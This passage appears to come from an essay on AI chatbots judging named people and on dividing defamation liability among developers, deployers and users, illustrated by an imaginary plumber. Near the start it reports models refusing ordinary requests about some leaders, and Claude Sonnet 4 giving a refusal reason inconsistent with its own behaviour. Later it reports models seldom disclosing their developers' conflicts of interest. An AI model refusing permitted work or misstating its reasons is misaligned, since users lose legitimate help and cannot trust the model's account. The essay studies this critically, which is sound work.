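| Leader | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Pro | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donald Trump, United States | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| King Charles III, United Kingdom | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Lai Ching-te, Taiwan | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, Turkey | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Mohammed bin Salman, Saudi Arabia | 0 | 1 | 4 |
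| Xi Jinping, China | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| King Vajiralongkorn, Thailand | 0 | 1 | 0 |

In one refusal about Erdoğan, Claude Sonnet 4 gave as its reason that it would not write such material about "any political figure, regardless of country", but it had written all five flyers about Trump. Gemini 3 Pro cited Thailand's law against insulting the king, although the requests came from Australia. The Oversight Board warns that a model's stated reasons are not reliable evidence of why it refused, and the Board could not determine the cause.

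A flyer could endanger someone who carried it in Bangkok, so there is a case for caution, but a short warning about the law would address that danger better than refusing a user in Sydney. Refusing was not inevitable, since xAI's Grok 4 Fast refused none of these requests about any country. People using today's apps may see different results, because the tests were in English, queried the underlying models directly, and included several models that newer versions have since replaced.

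These refusals protected the rulers whose own laws already protect them most, much as a blanket refusal to discuss private people helps those who have actually been convicted of crimes.

Refusing also doesn't remove the model's judgement from its other answers. Participants in the Algorithms+Elections Project almost never received a voting recommendation, yet the answers still leaned politically, and Buyl and colleagues found clear differences in plain descriptions. A user who reads that a model takes no position may trust its descriptions too much.

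A model should still refuse some questions. xAI was right to stop Grok from saying who should be executed, because the answer helps nobody make a decision and could encourage an attack. Neither objection applies to a question about whether a senator has kept her promises.

### Ways to judge with less risk

A model could report other people's judgements with their sources and offer none of its own. Readers could then see who holds each view and check it, and the person described could reply to those who hold it. But the system still chooses whom to quote, which is why the February 2025 instruction to Grok was so effective. Models can also misreport opinion. *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (2026) compared models' estimates of Kamala Harris's popularity in 2024 with polls and found that they consistently overestimated it. Versions with internet access were not reliably better. Estimates of popularity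 can at least be checked against published polls, but "critics say" can refer to one angry post. The only published judgements of a private person may be a few anonymous reviews.

Another proposal is to hold everybody to one standard, so that changing something irrelevant does not change the answer. An honest standard will still give some people low scores. Testers can swap two names while keeping the facts the same, ask in another language, or change the label that tells the model who built it. Models failed versions of the last two tests in the studies by Guzman Piedrahita and Lehr. A model could pass all three and still apply a bad standard, such as judging politicians only by their legislative experience, which would always favour incumbents. But consistency is much easier to measure than fairness, and a company whose model failed could not blame the failure on a difference of values.

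American defamation law offers good reasons for treating public and private people differently. In *Gertz v. Robert Welch*, the Supreme Court reasoned that public figures have usually chosen to invite attention and can more easily get a reply heard. Both reasons apply to AI answers, and models also have more information about public figures. But power and fame do not always go together. A landlord with 500 tenants may be unknown outside one town, and a teenager in a viral video may be briefly famous. A better test would be whether the judgement concerns a role in which the person affects others. A model could then discuss the landlord's court record with his tenants but decline to rate him as a husband.

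Models could also criticise conduct but not character. For example, a model could report that a council member missed votes without calling her lazy, which would assume a reason for her absences. Some models already seem to treat character differently. *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025) reports that twelve models were more likely to abstain when asked which candidate was, for example, "weak", "incompetent" or "ethical" than when asked which was "tenacious" or "popular". The cause is unclear, but the first group contains more serious judgements.

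The distinction between conduct and character does not hold when the conduct forms a pattern. If a contractor has taken deposits from thirty customers and done no work, "dishonest" is a fair description, and omitting it would benefit only him. For a single incident, the user loses very little if the model describes only the conduct. The same restriction should apply to compliments. "Her patients had fewer complications than the hospital's average" is more useful than "she is a brilliant surgeon", and much easier to correct if it is false.

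None of these approaches deals with a model judging its own maker. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) proposes treating chatbots like fiduciaries, advisers such as lawyers who must put their clients' interests first. Under this proposal, Grok would tell a user who asked about Musk that it is unlikely to be neutral because of who owns it. If the conflict could seriously harm the user, it might decline to answer and explain why. Finke and Casper also recommend disclosure, which Claude models already provided in a small fraction of their tests.

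Models still rarely disclose conflicts of interest. *Value Leakage* (2026) describes a test in which users asked for advice about a job offer, and the model's developer was either their current employer or the company making the offer. Only Claude Fable 5 acknowledged the possible conflict at a meaningful rate, often when Anthropic was making the offer. A model can disclose a conflict and still give biased advice, and the disclosure doesn't show how biased the advice is. For questions about the executives of a model's developer, also asking a competitor's model is probably a better safeguard.

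## How liability should be divided among developer, deployer and user

A user can guard against one company's bias by also asking a competitor's model, but this doesn't protect the person the answer describes. If that person loses a job because of a false answer, they bear the loss unless the law makes someone else pay. Liability could fall on the *developer*, which builds the model; the *deployer*, which puts it in a product; or the *user*, who types the prompt. One company can be both developer and deployer, as Google is for AI Overviews.

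Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025) find in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* that every legal system that has ruled on the matter treats AI systems as objects, like cars or dogs, so a person or company must be responsible for the harm they cause. In a 2024 case, Air Canada suggested that its website's chatbot was responsible for its own actions after it gave a passenger wrong advice about bereavement fares. A tribunal in British Columbia disagreed and ordered the airline to pay about C$800.

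Law professors and companies have made five main proposals for dividing the responsibility. Four situations involving Paul Denby, an imaginary plumber, show where they differ:

- A customer asks a chatbot whether Denby is any good, reads that he went to prison for theft, which is false, and hires somebody else.
- Denby sends the company proof that he has no criminal record, and the chatbot keeps telling people about the prison sentence.
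- A rival asks the chatbot to write a post accusing Denby of theft and puts it on a neighbourhood website.
- A court really did find that Denby had kept two customers' deposits, and the chatbot summarises the ruling accurately in a way that makes him look terrible.

### Users who ask for an accusation or pass it on

Developers' terms of service commonly make users responsible for what they do with the output. OpenAI's, for example, make users responsible for ensuring that their content, including the chatbot's replies, does not break the law. This rule is fair for Denby's rival, who chose the accusation and the audience and knew the story was invented. If using a chatbot excused him, anybody could escape a libel suit by having a chatbot write the libel.

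Defamation law already applies to people who post falsehoods online. Day on Torts' *Defamation based on Facebook post affirmed* describes *Austin v. Plese*, in which a Tennessee appeals court in March 2025 upheld a $75,000 verdict against a person who had written on Facebook, during a dispute, that a neighbour had pleaded guilty to deadly conduct with a gun. The neighbour had pleaded guilty years earlier to an offence called "deadly conduct", but to get a better deal in a drunk-driving case. Nobody used AI, but a chatbot summarising that court record could easily make the same mistake, and a person who posted its summary would face the same kind of claim.

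In *When AI defames, is a human to blame?*, the journalist Satterfield (2026) reports on a University of Tennessee coach whose defamation suit tests how the law treats AI-generated content. Coaches at large universities may find it harder to win than the Facebook neighbour because they are often public figures. In *Curtis Publishing v. Butts* (1967), the US Supreme Court applied the stricter rules for public figures to the University of Georgia's athletic director, a former head coach, but he still won. *The Saturday Evening Post* had accused him of fixing a football game, relying on an insurance salesman who said he had accidentally overheard a telephone call. Nobody at the magazine had looked at the salesman's notes.

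A user who posts a chatbot's accusation against a coach relies on a doubtful source, but the Supreme Court held in *St. Amant v. Thompson* (1968) that failing to investigate is not enough for actual malice. The user must have had serious doubts about the accusation's truth, though obvious reasons to distrust the source can be evidence of those doubts. If every answer carries a warning that the chatbot makes mistakes, the warning is arguably one of those reasons. Such warnings helped OpenAI defeat Mark Walters's defamation suit, but they could be evidence against a user who ignored them.

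Section 230 could protect some users, because it covers them as well as online services when they pass on somebody else's information. In *Barrett v. Rosenthal* (2006), California's supreme court held that a woman who had reposted another person's article in online newsgroups was immune. If a chatbot's answer is the developer's own statement, somebody who copies it word for word might claim the same immunity. Denby's rival would have a weak claim to immunity, because he helped create the accusation by asking for it.

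If users were liable for everything, many would be liable without having done anything wrong. Denby's customer asked an ordinary question, believed the reply and told nobody. The terms of service cannot transfer the blame to her, and they cannot remove Denby's right to sue the company, because he never agreed to them. The Daily Record's *Courts test new frontier of defamation law as AI enters the mix* (2025) reports legal experts' view that developers, platforms and users could all be liable, depending on how far a human was involved. On that approach, the rival is the main defendant if he asks for a lie, but the company is the only plausible defendant if nobody asked for one.

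### Companies that ignore a complaint

Eugene Volokh's proposal focuses on what an AI company does after it learns of a particular falsehood. He developed it after a chatbot invented a federal prosecution of a man he calls R.R., along with quotations about it attributed to real publications. In *Knowing/Reckless Falsehood Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies*, published on The Volokh Conspiracy, he accepts that nobody at the company could have foreseen this when designing the system. But if R.R. alerts the company, an employee can search the publications and find that the quotations are not there.

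Volokh suggests that the company keep a table of false assertions and check each answer against the table before the user sees it. The company would write this software once and add an entry whenever somebody proved another assertion false. A company that did not act fairly promptly would be repeating a statement it knew to be false, which is actual malice.

Volokh supports this with cases about people who did not write the libel. In *Harte-Hanks v. Connaughton* (1989), a newspaper lost partly because nobody there had listened to tapes that might have cleared the man it accused. In 1952 a California court held that a tavern owner could be liable for a remark on the wall of the men's lavatory about a woman, because the bartender had not removed it promptly after her husband complained. An AI company has more control over its software than a tavern owner has over his customers.

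Filters meant to block false claims about a person miss new wordings and block some accurate sentences. Volokh concedes both points but would require companies to take only reasonable steps. A company that says a workable filter is impossible would have to prove it, and he doubts this is true of companies whose models do well on the bar exam. He would not make a company investigate a real dispute, such as when a credible newspaper has made an accusation and the person denies it.

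This seems right for Denby's second situation, but it does little for the first. The customer read about the prison sentence before Denby could complain, and he may never find out why she did not call. Volokh would therefore also let private people sue over careless design even if they had not complained.

John Goldberg, a Harvard law professor, reviewed Volokh's work for Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship. He finds most of the analysis persuasive but is less worried about companies facing too much liability. A job applicant who can prove that an employer rejected her because of an AI answer has a strong claim. But someone who only hears from a friend that a chatbot is making false accusations against them will struggle to show who else read the accusations and what harm they caused. A prominent disclaimer may also make judges doubt that the answer caused any loss. Goldberg notes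 that a draft restatement of American defamation law would limit plaintiffs without specific evidence of harm to nominal damages, typically a dollar.

He also expects politics to favour the companies. Congress passed Section 230 after a single New York ruling alarmed the internet industry, and it could pass a similar immunity for AI after a few large verdicts. In his view, "the more reasonable fear may be too little" liability. Three years later, no American court appears to have awarded damages, which supports his doubts about plaintiffs' prospects, but Congress has not passed such an immunity.

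### Treating the model as a product

Defamation liability depends on what someone knew or should have checked, which is hard to apply when no person wrote the statement. In *Bots Behaving Badly*, an article introduced in The Volokh Conspiracy, Nina Brown proposes using product liability, which lets people sue manufacturers over dangerous designs. Under the usual American test, the plaintiff identifies a reasonable alternative design, and the court weighs the harm it would have prevented against its cost and the resulting loss of usefulness.

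Denby could propose that the chatbot check for a source that names him before saying he went to prison. If it found none, it would reply that it had no reliable information. His expert could run 1,000 questions about ordinary tradespeople with and without the check. If the check removed 45 of 50 false accusations and blocked 20 accurate answers, the jury would have concrete figures to weigh. He would not need to show that anyone at the company had heard of him.

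New York University's Technology Law and Policy Clinic urged the judge in *Walters* to take a similar approach. According to Law360's *Amicus Warns Against Immunity, Lays Out Path Forward In ChatGPT Defamation Case* (2025), the clinic called both parties' positions "all-or-nothing" and asked whether OpenAI could have prevented the error with a different design. Walters had offered no evidence of such a design.

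American courts have been reluctant to treat words as products. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), the Ninth Circuit appeals court refused to apply product liability to the ideas in a book after two people became seriously ill from relying on an encyclopedia to choose wild mushrooms. According to the Free Speech Center's *How Does the First Amendment Govern Liability for AI*, the court feared that liability would lead authors to avoid subjects such as cutting trees or keeping bees. It distinguished the book from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as technical tools, like a compass. A chatbot can be used like a book, to read about a person's life, or like a chart, to look up whether he has a conviction.

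Another difficulty is that product liability mainly compensates people for physical injury and damaged property, not lost reputation. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026, expressly includes software. It covers medically recognised psychological harm but not purely financial losses. Someone who became clinically depressed because of a false accusation might therefore have a claim, but Denby, who only lost a customer, would not.

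Product liability also has no established defence of truth, which defeats a defamation claim. Unless courts adopted that defence, Denby might argue that a system which described his real court case so harshly was badly designed. American courts would probably apply defamation law's rules for public figures to product claims too. The preacher Jerry Falwell lost his libel claim over a parody in *Hustler* but won damages for emotional distress. In 1988 the Supreme Court overturned that award because he had not proved actual malice. A senator who presented a libel claim as a product liability claim would probably fare no better.

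Jane Bambauer, a law professor at the University of Florida, starts instead by asking whether an AI company owes people a duty of care at all. James, in *Negligent AI Speech*, summarises her as arguing that courts should begin by presuming that AI output deserves the same treatment as Google search results or mass media. This presumption is sensible for bad advice, since American law rarely holds search engines or newspapers liable for it. It is much less helpful for defamation, because newspapers are liable for what they print and search engines mostly are not.

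Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley, in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech* (2024), examined the kinds of output that testers try to provoke, including false accusations, and found many obstacles to holding anybody liable in the United States. They still oppose blanket immunity, because liability should depend on how the particular system works. A customer may be unable to tell a chatbot that repeats a false news report from one that invents Denby's prison sentence, but only the second could have avoided the error by reading its source.

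### Correction before damages

Most people in Denby's position want the accusation to stop. A rule that gave the company a fixed time to correct the answer, and let him claim damages only if the company missed the deadline, could help him within weeks and without a lawyer. It would also spare companies from paying for errors they could not have known about. German courts already order companies, without proof of fault, to stop repeating falsehoods, but the person still has to sue.

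Texas, Washington and North Dakota have adopted versions of a 1993 model law on ordinary libel. Under these laws, a publisher that makes a proper correction within 45 days of a request owes only provable financial losses. The correction must be reasonably likely to reach substantially the same audience as the original statement.

This last requirement could suit chatbots better than newspapers, which cannot contact everybody who read a story. A company that keeps its logs could find the customer's conversation and tell her that the answer about Denby was false. This would intrude on users' privacy, because somebody would have to search private conversations for Denby's name. An automatic search that alerted only the users who had received the accusation would reduce this problem, but would not help readers without accounts.

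A correction may also not last. Cheek and Thomas (2025), in *Defamed by a Llama*, warn that a model can keep repeating a falsehood after the original source corrects it. James Keene says that Google's false claim about him returned after he complained. A correction rule therefore needs a deadline and a penalty for repetition, which would bring it closer to Volokh's proposal.

Someone harmed before a correction would still be worse off after it. For example, a correction would not have brought back the customers who cancelled their contracts with Wolf River Electric. The model law would still let a company in Wolf River's position recover such provable losses, but a stricter version that allowed damages only after the AI company had failed to act would not. The stricter version would also let every AI company make one false statement about each person without owing damages, which would give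 it little reason to prevent errors before anybody complains.

### Little or no liability

The case for protecting AI companies rests partly on free speech. Readers benefit from what a model writes even though it has no opinions to express. Volokh points out that American courts protect advertising, corporate speech and even foreign propaganda largely for the sake of their audiences. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made people ask the post office in writing before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad.

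*The Listener's First Amendment* illustrates the same idea with an animal. In 1983 a federal appeals court wrote that Blackie the Talking Cat, whose owners had charged people to hear him speak, was not a person and so had no rights under the Bill of Rights. The court did not settle whether people who wanted to hear him had rights. Developers can also claim a free-speech interest of their own. *AI, Free Speech, and Fitting LLMs Into Existing Law* (2025), from the James Madison Institute, a think tank, treats the choice of training data and safety rules as an expressive decision, much like an editor's.

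Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, whose chatbots play fictional characters, after her 14-year-old son formed an intense attachment to one of them and died by suicide. The company asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss *Garcia v. Character Technologies* on First Amendment grounds. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway agreed that the company could rely on its users' right to receive speech. But she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech, because the company had not explained why words that a language model strings together should count. She also allowed product liability claims to proceed over the app's design, but not over the ideas in its conversations.

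The case concerned a death rather than a reputation, and the companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so an appeal court will not review the ruling. If other judges followed it, AI developers could lose defences in American libel suits as well as in lawsuits like Garcia's, because actual malice and the other constitutional limits on libel suits exist to protect speech. If a chatbot's output were not speech, a state could in principle make its developer pay for every false accusation, however careful the company had been.

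Developers could still be sued for libel even if courts accepted that AI output is protected speech. Volokh (2024), in *First Amendment Limits on AI Liability*, thinks the Constitution probably protects AI output about as well as human writing, with the same exceptions, including defamation. AEI's *AI Speech Is Protected but Not Immune from Liability* takes the same position, and the James Madison Institute also wants to keep defamation law. The constitutional argument therefore supports requiring plaintiffs to prove fault, which American law mostly does already.

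Complete immunity needs a different justification, such as the cost of lawsuits. Volokh acknowledges in *"Large Libel Models" Lawsuits, the Aggregate Costs of Liability* (The Volokh Conspiracy) that allowing any claims will bring many more, including bad ones. Big companies can afford this more easily than new competitors, and developers may make their tools less useful to avoid being sued. Jurors without technical training would also have to decide which designs are feasible, though they already do so for cars and medicines.

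Nobody knows how much it would cost to compensate people for damaging falsehoods about them in chatbot answers. Suppose people ask a chatbot about named individuals 100 million times a day, and one answer in 100,000 contains a damaging falsehood. That makes 1,000 falsehoods a day. If one in a thousand of them causes a provable loss of $10,000, full compensation would cost $3.65 million a year, a small sum for a large developer. If one in ten does, it would cost $365 million. Legal fees could exceed either figure. Companies hold the logs that would narrow these estimates, so a company that asks legislators for protection from crushing liability should be able to give them an estimate based on its own data.

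Volokh rejects a narrower protection for information that readers understand to be preliminary, modelled on the protection many states give to good-faith reports of suspected child abuse. He argues that officials know they must investigate such reports, whereas people often act on an AI answer without checking it. Stevens (2025), a fellow of the Walter Bradley Center, objects more fundamentally that reputation should matter far more than the convenience of "confirmed lying machines". His phrase is too dismissive of tools that many people find useful, but the people who benefit from a chatbot are usually not the people it accuses, and immunity would leave the accused to bear the harm so that others could benefit.

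Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that statutes written for one technology tend to become outdated and favour the established companies that help to shape them. He prefers to let judges apply general legal principles to new problems. He is arguing against new regulation, but his argument would also apply to a special immunity for AI companies, since that would be a statute written for one technology too.

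### The four situations compared

The table shows who would pay Denby under each proposal, assuming that he can prove his loss and that courts treat him as a private person.

| | One customer reads a fabrication | Repeated after he complains | A rival requests and posts it | Harsh but accurate | Pressure to block too much |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users answer | Nobody. | Nobody, unless a reader repeats it. | The rival. | Nobody. | Low for companies. Users may hesitate to share true answers. |
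| Companies answer for fault | The company, if he proves carelessness. | The company. | The rival. | Nobody. | Moderate, mostly after complaints. |
| Product liability | The company, if a better design was available. | The company. | The rival, and perhaps the company if it lacked ordinary safeguards. | Nobody, if truth is a defence. | High if juries expect near-perfection. |
| Correction first | Nobody, if the company corrects it in time. | The company. | The rival, if he refuses to retract. | Nobody. | High, because a complaint alone starts the clock. |
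| Little or no liability | Nobody. | Nobody. | The rival. | Nobody. | None from the law. |
| *Who could prevent it most cheaply* | The company, through design. | The company. | The rival. | There is no wrong to prevent. | |

The last row uses a test from the legal scholar Guido Calabresi's *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), which argued that the loss should fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. The rival could have avoided the third harm at no cost by not lying. Once Denby had complained, the company could have stopped the repetition with a short investigation and a filter. The customer in the first situation could have telephoned Denby, but few people ask a plumber whether he has been to prison. A check built into the chatbot would cost much less than making every customer investigate.

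Holding users responsible for lies they request is compatible with holding companies responsible for their own errors. It is harder to decide how much care the law should require of a company before anyone complains. The design test gives companies a reason to prevent errors about people who will never discover them, but it is more expensive to litigate than a rule that makes companies liable for ignoring complaints.

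The fourth situation matters because a company gains little from telling the truth about Denby. If it received 10,000 complaints a year, a quarter of them about accurate answers, and each took $200 of staff time to check, checking them all would cost $2 million. Blocking every disputed statement would cost almost nothing, but would hide 2,500 accurate statements from customers, tenants and parents. American copyright law has a similar problem, because websites that remove material promptly after a complaint are safe from damages, so they have little reason to defend a user who did nothing wrong.

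A correction rule could counter this by requiring evidence with each complaint, such as a certificate showing no convictions, and by making people pay for knowingly false complaints. It could also treat a company as having met its duty if it checked a reliable public record, even if the record later turns out to be wrong. Denby could not then get the court's finding removed by complaining, and the company would have no legal reason to remove it.

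### The company in the middle

The comparison so far treats the developer and deployer as one company, but many businesses build products on somebody else's model. Suppose a software firm adds a large developer's model to a program that landlords use to assess tenants. The firm chooses the model, writes the hidden instructions, and decides whether the system searches the web, which sources it may use and where any warning appears. Above all, the firm knows that every question will be about a named person and that a landlord may act on the answer, while the developer may know none of this.

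A deployer that uses an AI model to screen tenants can prevent some errors at the lowest cost. It could limit the system to documents the applicant has supplied, or test several models on real tenancy records and reject those that confuse people with similar names. But the deployer cannot retrain the model, and may not know why the model invents evictions. A fair division would hold the deployer liable for its own choices and the developer liable for errors the deployer had no reasonable way to discover, especially if the developer had overstated the model's accuracy.

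Putting all the liability on either the developer or the deployer would weaken the other's incentive to prevent harm. A landlord-software firm that never paid damages would have no legal reason to avoid the cheapest model, and a developer that never paid them could leave its small customers to deal with the lawsuits. Developers can already shift some of these costs to business customers through *indemnity* clauses, in which the customer promises to cover the developer's losses from legal claims. Such a clause determines which company finally pays, but it does not stop a tenant from suing the developer.

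Complaints also need to reach the company that can act on them. The tenant will usually know only the landlord, who may know only the software firm. Keene's difficulty in linking Google's apologies to the people who controlled its overviews would be greater if those people worked for another company. A law could require developers to provide an address for complaints and deployers to forward them there within a few days. A deployer that failed to forward a complaint would then be liable for later repetitions of the statement, and so would a developer that received the complaint and did nothing.

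The media lawyer Lambert describes a hypothetical case in which a reporter prints an AI system's false claim about a football player without checking it. The player says the claim ruined his chance of joining the National Football League, and he sues the reporter, the newspaper and the AI company. The reporter and the newspaper should bear most of the loss, because checking such claims is their job and they published this one to their readers. The AI company's liability would depend on whether it had been careless and whether it could have expected a reporter to check.

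### Models that nobody can recall

Some developers publish a model's *weights*, the numerical settings it learned in training, so anyone can download and run it. The developer of such an open-weight model cannot filter out mentions of Denby's prison sentence on other people's computers, and has no logs showing who read about it. Complaining to the developer is therefore nearly useless to him, though it may improve the next version.

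He should complain instead to whoever runs the copy. A business that offers the model to the public is a deployer and can block the accusation, change models or close the service. Someone who runs it privately at home is both deployer and user. If that person reads the accusation and tells nobody, Denby is unlikely to find out. If they post it, Denby has an obvious person to sue, though that person may have no money.

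The developer still makes the important decision to release the model. Product liability suits this case better than a rule based on complaints, since manufacturers also lose control of what they sell. A court could ask how the developer tested the model on private people, whether it disclosed the weaknesses it found and whether a safer version was available. American law sometimes requires manufacturers to warn customers about dangers they discover after a sale, but usually requires a recall only if a statute or regulator demands it or the company has started one. Developers could reasonably be required to publish warnings and improved versions, but not to retrieve every copy.

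Users can also retrain an open-weight model or remove its safeguards. If Denby's rival retrains one on hundreds of invented stories about him, the original developer should not be liable, just as a paper manufacturer should not be liable for a libellous leaflet. Making developers responsible for all later changes would probably end the free release of models, which lets outsiders test them and gives small businesses an alternative to the largest companies. The EU's Product Liability Directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into a commercial product can be liable for defects in that software.

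Developers could also publish a list of known falsehoods for everyone running the model to block, much as the Swiss Apertus project distributes a file of deletion requests. But a readable list would itself spread the accusations and name the people accused. Encoding the entries so that software can match them but people cannot read them would hide the names. However, the simplest encodings match only exact wording, and a model may describe Denby's imaginary prison sentence differently each time.
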